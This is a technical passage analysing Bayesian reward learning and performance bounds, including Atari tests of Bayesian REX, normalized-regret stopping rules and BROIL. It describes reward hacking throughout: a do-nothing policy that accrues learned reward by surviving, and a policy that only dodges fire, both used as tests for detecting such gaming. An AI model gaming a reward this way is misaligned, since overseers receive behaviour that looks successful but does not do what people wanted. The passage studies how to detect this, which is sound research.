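The units of predicted return depend on the norm constraint and the scale of the learned features, and they do not convert to game points at a fixed rate. In Beam Rider, one unit of mean predicted return corresponds to 28 points for the weakest policy tested and 45 for the strongest. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an early version of this work, notes that the scale of the true reward is unknown, so the results are most useful for comparing policies. The Atari experiments can show whether the bounds rank policies correctly, but not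 whether the bounds hold 95% of the time.

### Beam Rider and the policy that does nothing

For each game, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true score and saved its policy at four stages of training, labeled A to D from worst to best. These are unrelated to policies A and B in the running example. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, they also tested a "no-op" policy that never presses a button. After the ship is hit, no more enemies appear until the player moves, so this policy survives until the emulator times out.

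| Beam Rider policy | True score | Steps per run | Mean predicted return | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 481 | 1,373 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Checkpoint B | 703 | 1,413 | 22.7 | 11.9 |
| Checkpoint C | 1,829 | 2,390 | 45.5 | 24.9 |
| Checkpoint D | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| No-op | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |

The bounds rank the checkpoints correctly. The best demonstration scored only 1,332, so the method had to extrapolate for C and D. But better checkpoints also survive longer, so counting steps would produce the same ranking. Brown and colleagues noticed this and added the no-op policy as a test. If the learned reward is slightly positive at every step, a long run that achieves nothing can accumulate a high learned return.

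The no-op policy ranks first of the five by mean predicted return but last, by a wide margin, by the lower bound. The researchers suggest that probabilistic worst-case bounds may help to detect reward hacking, where a policy earns a high learned reward without doing what the person wanted.

### How episode length widens the spread

For any weight vector on the L2 sphere, the predicted return satisfies

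−‖Φ(π)‖₂ ≤ w·Φ(π) ≤ ‖Φ(π)‖₂.

In the running example, μ(A) = (3, 1) has length 3.16, so A's return must lie between −3.16 and 3.16. Unit length limits the weights, but nothing limits the feature sums, which grow with the number of steps. If T is the average length of a run and f is the average feature vector per step, then Φ(π) = T·f, and

lower bound = T × (5th percentile of w·f).

A longer run with the same f therefore scales the whole distribution of returns in proportion to its length. In Beam Rider, the no-op policy's bound is 1,660 below its mean, while checkpoint D's is 26 below, a ratio of 64. The no-op run is 34 times as long, so greater uncertainty per step accounts for only the remaining factor of 1.9.

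The no-op policy's bound is negative because at least 5% of the sampled rewards give the policy a negative average reward per step. The length of its runs cannot explain the sign, since multiplying by T never changes a sign. If its runs had been as short as checkpoint D's, with the same f, its mean would have been 3.0 and its bound −46, still the worst of the five.

Some of this uncertainty comes from features that the demonstrations provide no information about. The likelihood depends on w only through the predicted returns of the 12 demonstrations, so it constrains w in at most 12 of the 64 dimensions. In the other 52 or more, the posterior is symmetric around zero. Any part of Φ(π) in those dimensions adds nothing to the mean return but widens the spread, contributing a standard deviation of up to about one seventh of that part's length. For the no-op policy, a component of length 0.07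 per step in those dimensions would be enough to produce a bound of −1,557. Such a component affects a low percentile but not the mean, which is a good reason to look at both.

Two policies with the same feature sums get the same bound, so neither figure can reflect anything the features leave out. Brown writes that very few solutions have been proposed for knowing when features are inadequate.

### The do-nothing policy in five games

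The results for the other four games are less favourable than those for Beam Rider. Each cell below gives the figure for the no-op policy, followed by the range for checkpoints A to D. The last column shows each bound divided by the average length of a run, calculated from the published figures.

| Game | Steps, no-op | Mean predicted return | Lower bound | Lower bound per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
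| Beam Rider | 99,994 | 102.5 (17.1 to 57.6) | −1,557.1 (7.9 to 31.5) | −15.6 (5.8 to 10.6) |
| Breakout | 7,000 | 41.2 (1.5 to 13.9) | 1.0 (0.5 to 6.2) | 0.1 (2.5 to 6.8) |
| Seaquest | 99,994 | 2,471.6 (24.3 to 56.0) | 842.5 (10.8 to 25.4) | 8.4 (10.0 to 11.3) |
| Enduro | 3,322 | 245.9 (324.7 to 526.2) | −31.7 (48.2 to 192.9) | −9.5 (14.5 to 49.6) |
| Space Invaders | 504 | 18.8 (45.1 to 150.5) | 3.8 (20.6 to 63.8) | 7.5 (37.4 to 75.2) |

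In Enduro and Space Invaders, doing nothing does not prolong the game much, and the mean already ranks the no-op policy last, so the bound is needed only in the other three games. It fully corrects the mean's ranking in Beam Rider and partly corrects it in Breakout, where the no-op policy still ranks above checkpoint A. It fails in Seaquest, where the no-op policy's bound is 33 times that of the best checkpoint. The Seaquest and Beam Rider runs have the same length, so a very long run can produce either a very high or a very low bound.

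Dividing the bound by the number of steps ranks the no-op policy last in every game, so the posterior does contain evidence against doing nothing. In Seaquest, the length of the run obscures this evidence. But a per-step bound does not account for survival, which is part of playing these games well. In Beam Rider, checkpoints C and D have nearly equal per-step bounds, although D scores 41% more.

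Long runs cause the same problem in methods without a unit-norm constraint. Brown and colleagues also computed 5th percentiles from an ensemble of five separately trained reward networks, and from a single network with random last-layer weights switched off ("dropout"). For the no-op policy in Seaquest, the ensemble gave −28,210 and dropout gave +10,479. The ensemble also ranked checkpoint D below checkpoint A in Beam Rider. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the norm constraint, since the methods differ in other ways.

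### A good policy with a very low bound

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks, and the no-op policy never releases the ball. Brown and colleagues also evaluated a policy trained on the MAP reward. They then added a run from the MAP policy, ranked above the 12 demonstrations, and a run from the no-op policy, ranked below them, and ran the sampler again. The right-hand columns give the new results.

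| Breakout policy | True score | Steps | Mean, before | Bound, before | Mean, after | Bound, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 1.9 | 203 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Checkpoint B | 15.8 | 608 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Checkpoint C | 27.7 | 849 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| Checkpoint D | 41.2 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| MAP policy | 401.0 | 8,780 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
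| No-op | 0.0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the extra rankings were added, a designer who chose the policy with the highest bound would have deployed checkpoint D, which scores about a tenth as much as the MAP policy. Rejecting every policy with a negative bound would have discarded the best policy and kept the one that does nothing.

Run length explains little of this. The MAP policy's runs are only 25% longer than the no-op policy's, but the gap between its mean and its bound is almost 12 times as wide. Brown and colleagues suggest that the gap is wide because the MAP policy's play is unfamiliar. The best demonstration scored 32, so no demonstration reached the top rows of bricks, and the rankings did not rule out that the person wanted only the lower bricks destroyed. A low bound is thus a sign that a policy does something the demonstrations leave uncertain, which may be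 cheating or playing much better than the demonstrator.

The two extra rankings resolved this uncertainty in both directions. This is useful because it took only two runs and no retraining of the features, but the test was fairly easy, since the new runs came from the policies being evaluated. The same approach worked less well in Seaquest. Adding one 3,000-step no-op run, ranked last, lowered the no-op policy's bound from 842.5 to −578.2, but the bound for checkpoint D, the highest scorer, fell below those of B and C.

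The Breakout results were reversed in Brown and Niekum's 2019 version, where the MAP policy had a bound of +75.7 and the no-op policy had a bound of −134.9. That version put the weights on the L1 sphere, but it also used 65 features trained only to predict rankings, a uniform prior, and different policies and run lengths, so the reversal can't be attributed to the norm. In Enduro, the highest-scoring policy in that version had the lowest bound, −176.5, so the Breakout MAP policy is not the only case of a mismatch between bound and score.

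Later methods build similar caution into the choice of outputs or the training of a policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a network to predict a fixed set of features on familiar language-model outputs, and rates a new output more pessimistically when the prediction error is large. This reduces reward hacking when a reward model picks the best of several answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when members of the agent's ensemble disagree about an action in a given state, or when human raters' estimates vary widely. Either rule could penalise excellent but unfamiliar behaviour, as happened with the MAP policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) is closer to the two added rankings. It repeatedly collects preferences between a run of the current best policy and a run of a reference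 policy, and uses them to learn a correction to the reward weights.

### Comparing runs of equal length

Tests with a fixed number of steps remove the effect of episode length. One of the researchers played Beam Rider in four ways for 1,000 steps each, and Enduro, a racing game, in four ways for 3,325 steps each.

| Game | Style of play | True score | Mean predicted return | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
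| Beam Rider | plays well | 1,092 | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| Beam Rider | tries to play but does badly | 396 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| Beam Rider | moves and shoots but avoids hitting enemies | 176 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Beam Rider | seeks out enemy bullets | 0 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Enduro | plays well | 177 | 246.7 | −113.2 |
| Enduro | passes cars, then lets them pass | 44 | 230.0 | −130.4 |
| Enduro | stays beside the last car | 0 | 190.8 | −160.6 |
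| Enduro | rams other cars | 0 | 148.4 | −214.3 |

The bounds rank all eight runs correctly within their games, including the run in which the agent only appeared to play. This is good evidence that the learned rewards depend on more than survival. It is weaker evidence that the bound is useful, because the means give the same order. In Enduro, even the good run has a negative bound, so a negative bound alone does not indicate reward hacking.

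The bounds look less reliable for comparing human and machine play, assuming that all the figures for a game come from the same posterior. In Beam Rider, checkpoint A has a higher bound than the good human run, 7.9 against 5.8, although the human scored more than twice as much in fewer steps. In Enduro, doing nothing has a bound of −31.7 and playing well has −113.2, over runs of almost equal length. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents like the checkpoints, so human play may have produced features that were less common in the demonstrations, which would lower its bound regardless of how good the play was.

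Space Invaders shows the effect of run length more directly. A human player who hid behind a barrier and never fired survived for 938 steps and had a bound of 39.0. One who shot at every other column of aliens scored 315 points but lasted only 728 steps and had a bound of 25.9. When Brown and colleagues used only the first 600 steps of each run, the player who hid had the lower bound, 13.8 compared with 15.0 for the one who shot.

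They also compared three Beam Rider policies over 2,000 steps. One, from an earlier version of the method, had learned to survive by moving rapidly left and right between two lines of enemy fire. It scored 2.2 points and had the lowest bound, 10.2. A policy trained on the MAP reward had a bound of 38.1 and scored 649, while a policy trained on the true score had a bound of 19.5 and scored 2,135. The bound therefore ranked the obvious hack last but overrated the policy trained on the MAP reward, which came from the same posterior used to compute the bound.

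### A zero point from the worst demonstration

The unit norm fixes the scale of the reward but not its zero point, and the zero point matters when runs differ in length. In Beam Rider, adding 0.016 to the reward at every step would lift the no-op policy's bound from −1,557 to about 43, above checkpoints A and B at about 30 and 35. (Bounds per step would keep their order, because each would rise by the same amount.)

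Bayesian REX sets a zero point through its prior. If τ₁ is the lowest-ranked demonstration, the prior is

log P(w) = 0 if w·Φ(τ₁) ≥ 0, and −∞ otherwise,

so the sampler rejects every weight vector that gives the worst demonstration a negative return. This is the rule that Brown and colleagues describe in words. The formula in their appendix, which Brown's dissertation repeats, instead requires exp(β w·Φ(τ₁)) to be less than zero. An exponential is never negative, so that condition would exclude every weight vector.

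The prior has the same effect as an error-free ranking of τ₁ at or above an imaginary run whose features all sum to zero. Rankings alone constrain only the differences between demonstrations, but combined with the prior they push the returns of all the demonstrations above zero. This helps explain why every checkpoint in the five games has a positive bound. In the 2019 version, which used a uniform prior, all four Enduro checkpoints had negative bounds, though that version also used different features and a different norm. The prior does not prevent negative bounds for runs unlike the demonstrations, such as the human runs in Enduro.

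Brown and colleagues adopted the prior so that a reinforcement learning algorithm could train well on the sampled rewards. The prior probably helps because an agent that receives a negative reward at most steps can do best by ending the game quickly. However, a prior that gives even the worst demonstration a positive return also favours rewards for surviving, which makes doing nothing look attractive.

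It is also hard to reconcile with the remedy of adding a no-op run as the new worst demonstration. If the prior had applied to that run in Breakout, every sampled reward would have given it a non-negative return. The screen barely changes while the player holds the ball, so the no-op policy could hardly have had a mean return of −5.0. The prior must have still applied to the original worst demonstration, or they dropped the prior for the second round of sampling.

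Brown found the same tendency in a related method that learns from automatically ranked runs. The learned rewards often included a small bonus for staying alive, so agents sometimes waited at the start screen to accumulate it. Adding four 500-step no-op runs at the bottom of the ranking encouraged the agents to play. This fix relies on the designer knowing that inaction is bad, and Brown notes that doing nothing may be the best policy in extremely risky situations.

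## Performance measures that cancel the length of the weights

Bounds on regret and return come in units that depend on the norm and on the features, so a person who has to decide whether a robot has learned enough cannot easily say what value would be acceptable. Trinh and colleagues object that a threshold in raw reward units is uninterpretable, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it gives an equivalent reward. They instead divide a policy's regret by the gap between the best policy and one that chooses its actions uniformly at random:

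nEVD(π, w) = [V*(w) − w·μ(π)] / [V*(w) − w·μ(π_rand)].

Here V*(w) is the return of the best policy under w, and nEVD stands for normalized expected value difference, or normalized regret. It is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for a policy that does no better than random behaviour. At 0.1, the policy keeps 90% of the best policy's advantage over random behaviour.

### How the scale and the constant cancel

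Replace the reward R by aR + b, with a > 0. Over an endless run, this changes every return V(π) to V′(π) = aV(π) + b/(1 − γ). The same policy is still the best one, and

nEVD′ = [aV* + b/(1 − γ) − aV(π) − b/(1 − γ)] / [aV* + b/(1 − γ) − aV(π_rand) − b/(1 − γ)]
  = a[V* − V(π)] / (a[V* − V(π_rand)])
  = nEVD.

Potential shaping cancels for the same reason.

This happens separately for each sampled reward, so a and b can differ from sample to sample. Rescaling a given set of sampled vectors from L2 to L1 length one therefore leaves every normalized regret unchanged. In the two-region example, the raw regrets for the weights (1, 0) and (2, 1) differed by a factor of √5 at L2 length one, but their normalized regrets are the same.

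If runs can end at different times, only the scale cancels.

### Why the weights stay on the sphere

Trinh and colleagues nevertheless keep w on the L2 sphere, as earlier work does. The sampler still needs a constraint like this because the learner computes normalized regret only after drawing the weights. Without one, a uniform prior over vectors of all lengths would have infinite total probability. Fixing the length also gives β a definite meaning.

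The ratio does not change the posterior. In the running example, the L2 and L1 spheres give w1 slightly different probabilities after the same answer, and normalizing the regrets afterwards does not remove the difference. The units of the features still affect the prior over directions, and too high a β can still make the bound too low.

### Equal stakes instead of equal length

Suppose the random baseline in the running example picks A or B with probability one half each.

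| True weights | Best return | Random return | Regret of the wrong choice | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 = (1, 0) | 3 (A) | 2.5 | 1 | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| w2 = (0.6, 0.8) | 3.76 (B) | 3.18 | 1.16 | 1.16/0.58 = 2 |

With two policies, the random return is halfway between their returns, so the wrong choice has a normalized regret of 2 under any reward that gives them different returns. A learner that minimizes expected normalized regret therefore picks A when the probability of w1 exceeds 0.5. With raw regret, that threshold was 0.54 for L2 lengths and 0.45 for L1 lengths.

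Dividing by the gap is the same as rescaling each weight vector so that its gap equals one. This replaces the assumption of equal length with the assumption that the person has the same amount at stake under every candidate reward, which is also a choice. Philosophers face a similar choice when they compare moral theories that have no common unit. The post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes max-mean normalization, which is closely related to the best-minus-random rule, while *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equalizing variance instead.

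The stakes also depend on which options are available. If we add the earlier policy C, with feature expectations (0, 3.5), and the baseline picks one of the three policies at random, the normalized regret of choosing B under w1 falls to 0.75, while that of choosing A under w2 falls only to 1.64. These two mistakes had equal normalized regret before C was added, even though C is not the best policy under either candidate.

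The ratio becomes unstable when random behaviour is nearly optimal. Suppose there are n options, of which n − 1 are equally good and one is worse by d. A random choice loses d/n on average, so choosing the bad option has a normalized regret of d/(d/n) = n, however small d is. If every policy has the same return, the ratio is 0/0. On an endless gridworld with one active feature per cell, this happens when all the weights are equal, and sampled weight vectors close to that direction have very small denominators.

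The 0.95-VaR ignores such extreme values if they make up at most 5% of the posterior, but an average does not.

### Deciding when a robot has seen enough

Trinh and colleagues use normalized regret as a stopping rule. After each new demonstration, the learner samples the posterior again and finds the best policy for the MAP reward. It then bounds the α-VaR of that policy's normalized regret in the same way as Brown and Niekum do for raw regret. If the bound is at most a chosen threshold ε, the learner stops asking. (The confidence level applies to a single check, so a learner that checks many times and stops at the first success has more chances to stop on an underestimate.)

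The first tests of the bound used 5-by-5 grids with four features and quantile levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The bounds were loose after one or two demonstrations but close to zero after five or six. At all three levels, they were at least as large as the true normalized regret in almost every grid. These results support the bound more than normalization, because a regret of zero is zero in any units. Normalization matters more at intermediate thresholds such as 0.3.

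The main experiment compared stopping rules in four simulated domains, with α = 0.95 and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. Two domains, a gridworld and a driving task, have discrete states. The other two, Lunar Lander and Lavaworld, are continuous. In Lavaworld, a robot has to reach a goal smoothly while avoiding lava. The simulated demonstrator started from random states and gave one optimal action at a time in the discrete domains and a whole optimal trajectory in the continuous ones.

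One baseline, the convergence rule, stops when the MAP policy has not changed for a set number of demonstrations. The other, the validation rule, holds back every third to seventh demonstration, depending on the setting, and stops when the MAP policy reproduces all the actions held back. The measure of accuracy was the F1 score,

F1 = TP / (TP + (FP + FN)/2),

where TP counts correct decisions to stop, FP counts decisions to stop while normalized regret was still above ε, and FN counts failures to stop when it was already below ε.

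In the discrete domains, the regret rule had an F1 score near 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer still, with a median difference of 12%, but was much less accurate. In the continuous domains, the regret rule needed fewer demonstrations than either baseline, but its F1 scores did not differ significantly from the validation rule's. The test favors the regret rule because neither baseline uses ε.

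In a small test with noisy demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and false positives stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal.

Trinh and colleagues also calculate that, for a threshold of 0.1, the older worst-case guarantees would require 1,624,056 demonstrations under Abbeel and Ng's bound and 3,654,126 under Syed and Schapire's. The sample formulas given earlier reproduce both numbers exactly with four features, a discount factor of 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. But in those formulas ε measures raw loss under weights of limited length. If the gap between the best and random policies is G, a normalized regret of 0.1 corresponds to a raw regret of 0.1G, and the required number is divided by G². With a gap of 5, Abbeel and Ng's bound would require about 65,000 demonstrations. That is still far too many, but the size of the advantage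 over the older bounds depends on the length of the weights.

The length of the weights also matters when the learner chooses which states to ask about. Asking about the state with the highest VaR of regret reduced the share of states needed by about 13%. The researchers used raw regret, reasoning that normalization is unnecessary when the learner is only comparing states. This would hold for a single reward, but when there are many sampled rewards, each has its own gap, and dividing by the gaps can change which state has the highest VaR.

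### Eleven people teaching a robot

In the user study, 11 participants taught a simulated robot in the gridworld and driving tasks without knowing which stopping rule was in use. For driving, they wrote their own weights, such as 1, 2, 3, −10 and −5, and the researchers scaled these to L2 length one. Afterwards, the participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot's policy matched what they wanted.

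| Task | Measure | Regret rule | Convergence rule | Validation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | share of states demonstrated | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Gridworld | average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving | share of states demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving | average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. With human demonstrators, the regret rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in simulation at the same threshold, even though 14% of the human demonstrations in gridworld and 8% in driving were suboptimal. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative states than the random ones in the simulations. The researchers set the threshold to 0.3 for everyone, so the study did not test whether people find a normalized threshold easier to interpret.

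A raw threshold can also be meaningful if something else fixes the scale. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, seek a policy whose raw regret is below ε with high posterior probability. In one of their gridworlds, the learner knows that the goal gives a reward of +100 and an ordinary step −1, and must infer only the penalties for three kinds of obstacle. A regret of 5 is then a twentieth of the goal's reward, and interpreting it requires no norm or random baseline.

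In their other grids, the known β sets the scale of the rewards. Their bound on the expected number of demonstrations is proportional to 1/(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))², so it depends on β and ε only through their product. Doubling all the rewards and the threshold ε while halving β leaves the bound unchanged.

### Percent improvement over a baseline

Sometimes a robot already has a safe but mediocre policy, and the question is whether the learned policy is better by a worthwhile margin. For this case, Trinh and colleagues define the percent improvement over a baseline as

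PIOB(π, w) = [w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_base)] / w·μ(π_base).

The robot stops when a lower bound on this quantity exceeds the person's threshold. Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change the quantity, but adding a constant does, because the constant cancels only in the numerator.

Suppose w2 is the true reward, the baseline is A and the robot has learned B. The improvement is 1.16/2.6, or 45%. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step raises both returns by 1, and the improvement becomes 1.16/3.6, or 32%. Subtracting 0.3 at every step lowers both returns by 3, and the improvement becomes 1.16/(−0.4), or −290%. B's return exceeds A's by 1.16 in all three cases. The measure therefore has part of the defect that Trinh and colleagues criticize in raw regret.

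Negative baseline returns are common. Under a uniform prior on the sphere, w and −w are equally likely, so half of the weight vectors give any particular baseline a negative return unless all its feature expectations are zero. In the simulated domains, F1 scores ranged from 0.95 to 1.00 for thresholds of 20%, 40% and 60%. But these tests used the same formula for the robot's bound and the true improvement, so they could not reveal the formula's dependence on the zero point. Dividing by V*(w) − w·μ(π_base) instead would give the share of the possible improvement that the robot achieves. Both the scale and the constant would then cancel, although the ratio would be unstable if the baseline were nearly optimal.

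### Balancing the average against the worst cases

The learner can also use its sampled rewards to choose a policy. The robust method of Brown and colleagues described earlier, Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL), maximizes

λ E[ψ(π, w)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ(π, w)],

where ψ is either the policy's return or its return minus the demonstrator's, CVaR_α averages over the worst 1 − α of the posterior, and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the result is the best policy for the mean reward, and at λ = 0 only the worst cases count.

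*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that CVaR is positively homogeneous, so multiplying every outcome by the same positive number multiplies CVaR by that number. Doubling all the sampled weight vectors therefore does not change the chosen policy. Changing the norm used in the constraint can change it, because each sample is then multiplied by its own factor.

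In the running example, suppose w1 and w2 are equally likely, ψ is the return, and α = 0.95, so that only the candidate with the lower return counts as the tail. A fair coin toss between A and B has a return of 2.5 under w1 on either sphere. On the L2 sphere its return under w2 is 3.18, so the tail is w1 and a cautious learner shifts probability towards A. On the L1 sphere its return under w2 is 2.27, so the tail is w2 and the learner shifts probability towards B.

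| Constraint | Choice at λ = 1 | Choice at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 sphere | always B | A with probability 0.81 |
| L1 sphere | always A | A with probability 0.375 |

With the probabilities in the last column, the return is the same under w1 and w2. Both rows have the same two candidate directions with the same probabilities, but making the learner more cautious moves it towards A under one norm and towards B under the other.

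The original BROIL algorithm is a linear program for discrete states and known dynamics. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extend it to continuous states and unknown dynamics. Their algorithm repeatedly runs the current policy, computes its return vᵢ under each sampled reward, and finds a cutoff σ for the tail. It then adjusts the policy along a weighted sum of the gradients of the vᵢ, in which sample i, with probability pᵢ, has the weight

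pᵢ × (λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if vᵢ ≤ σ, or λ otherwise).

With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, a sample in the tail counts six times as much as an equally probable one outside it. The length of a sample's weight vector affects whether vᵢ falls below σ and also multiplies the gradient of vᵢ. Lengthening the vector moves the sample deeper into the tail if the policy's return under it is negative, and away from the tail if the return is positive.

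In one of the paper's tests, a robot had to collect trash without entering a gray border, and learned from only three comparisons. It collected 8.4 pieces per run with λ = 0.8, compared with 1.6 for a policy trained on the mean reward and 3.4 for the best of the other methods. This is good evidence for hedging between rewards, although 8.4 is the result for the best value of λ. It does not show that unit length is the right scale for the hedge. The paper is also inconsistent about the norm, which is L2 in the description of a robot-arm test and L1 in the appendix on reward sampling.

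### When the length or the zero point carries information

Scaling every sample to the same length would be a mistake if the samples were already on a common scale. In a navigation test by Javed and colleagues, the robot knows the penalty for distance from the goal but not the reward for entering a gray region. Each step there has a reward of −500 with probability 5%, −40 with probability 5%, and otherwise 0, 40 or 50. The average reward is 5, so the robot cuts through the region when λ is high and almost entirely avoids it when λ is low. The researchers left these rewards unscaled. Scaling each pair of weights, on distance and on the gray region, to length one would have changed both −500 and −40 to about −1.

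The zero point of each sampled reward also matters. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), whose method plans for the worst of a set of sampled rewards, points out that shifting all the features by a constant vector can change the plan. In the running example, subtracting μ(B) from both policies' feature expectations gives B a return of zero under every reward, while A earns 1 under w1 and −1.16 under w2, so the worst-case rule picks B. If we subtract μ(A) instead, it picks A. The choice changes because the returns shift by w·μ(B) or w·μ(A), which depends on the sampled w, rather than by the same amount for every sample.

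The paper therefore measures rewards relative to a reference point, and compares three options: the starting state, the average features in the training environment, and a term that reflects how much reward is available overall. The training average worked best in its gridworld, but the researchers expect the best choice to depend on the situation. Subtracting the demonstrator's return in BROIL also sets the zero point, but doesn't change the length of each sampled weight vector.

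Using normalized regret in BROIL would remove both. The objective would still be linear in the policy's feature expectations for each sample, so a linear program could optimize it once the learner had found the best policy for every sampled reward. In the running example, the most cautious policy would be a fair coin toss under either norm. However, CVaR averages over the whole tail, so a few samples under which random behaviour is nearly optimal could dominate the result.
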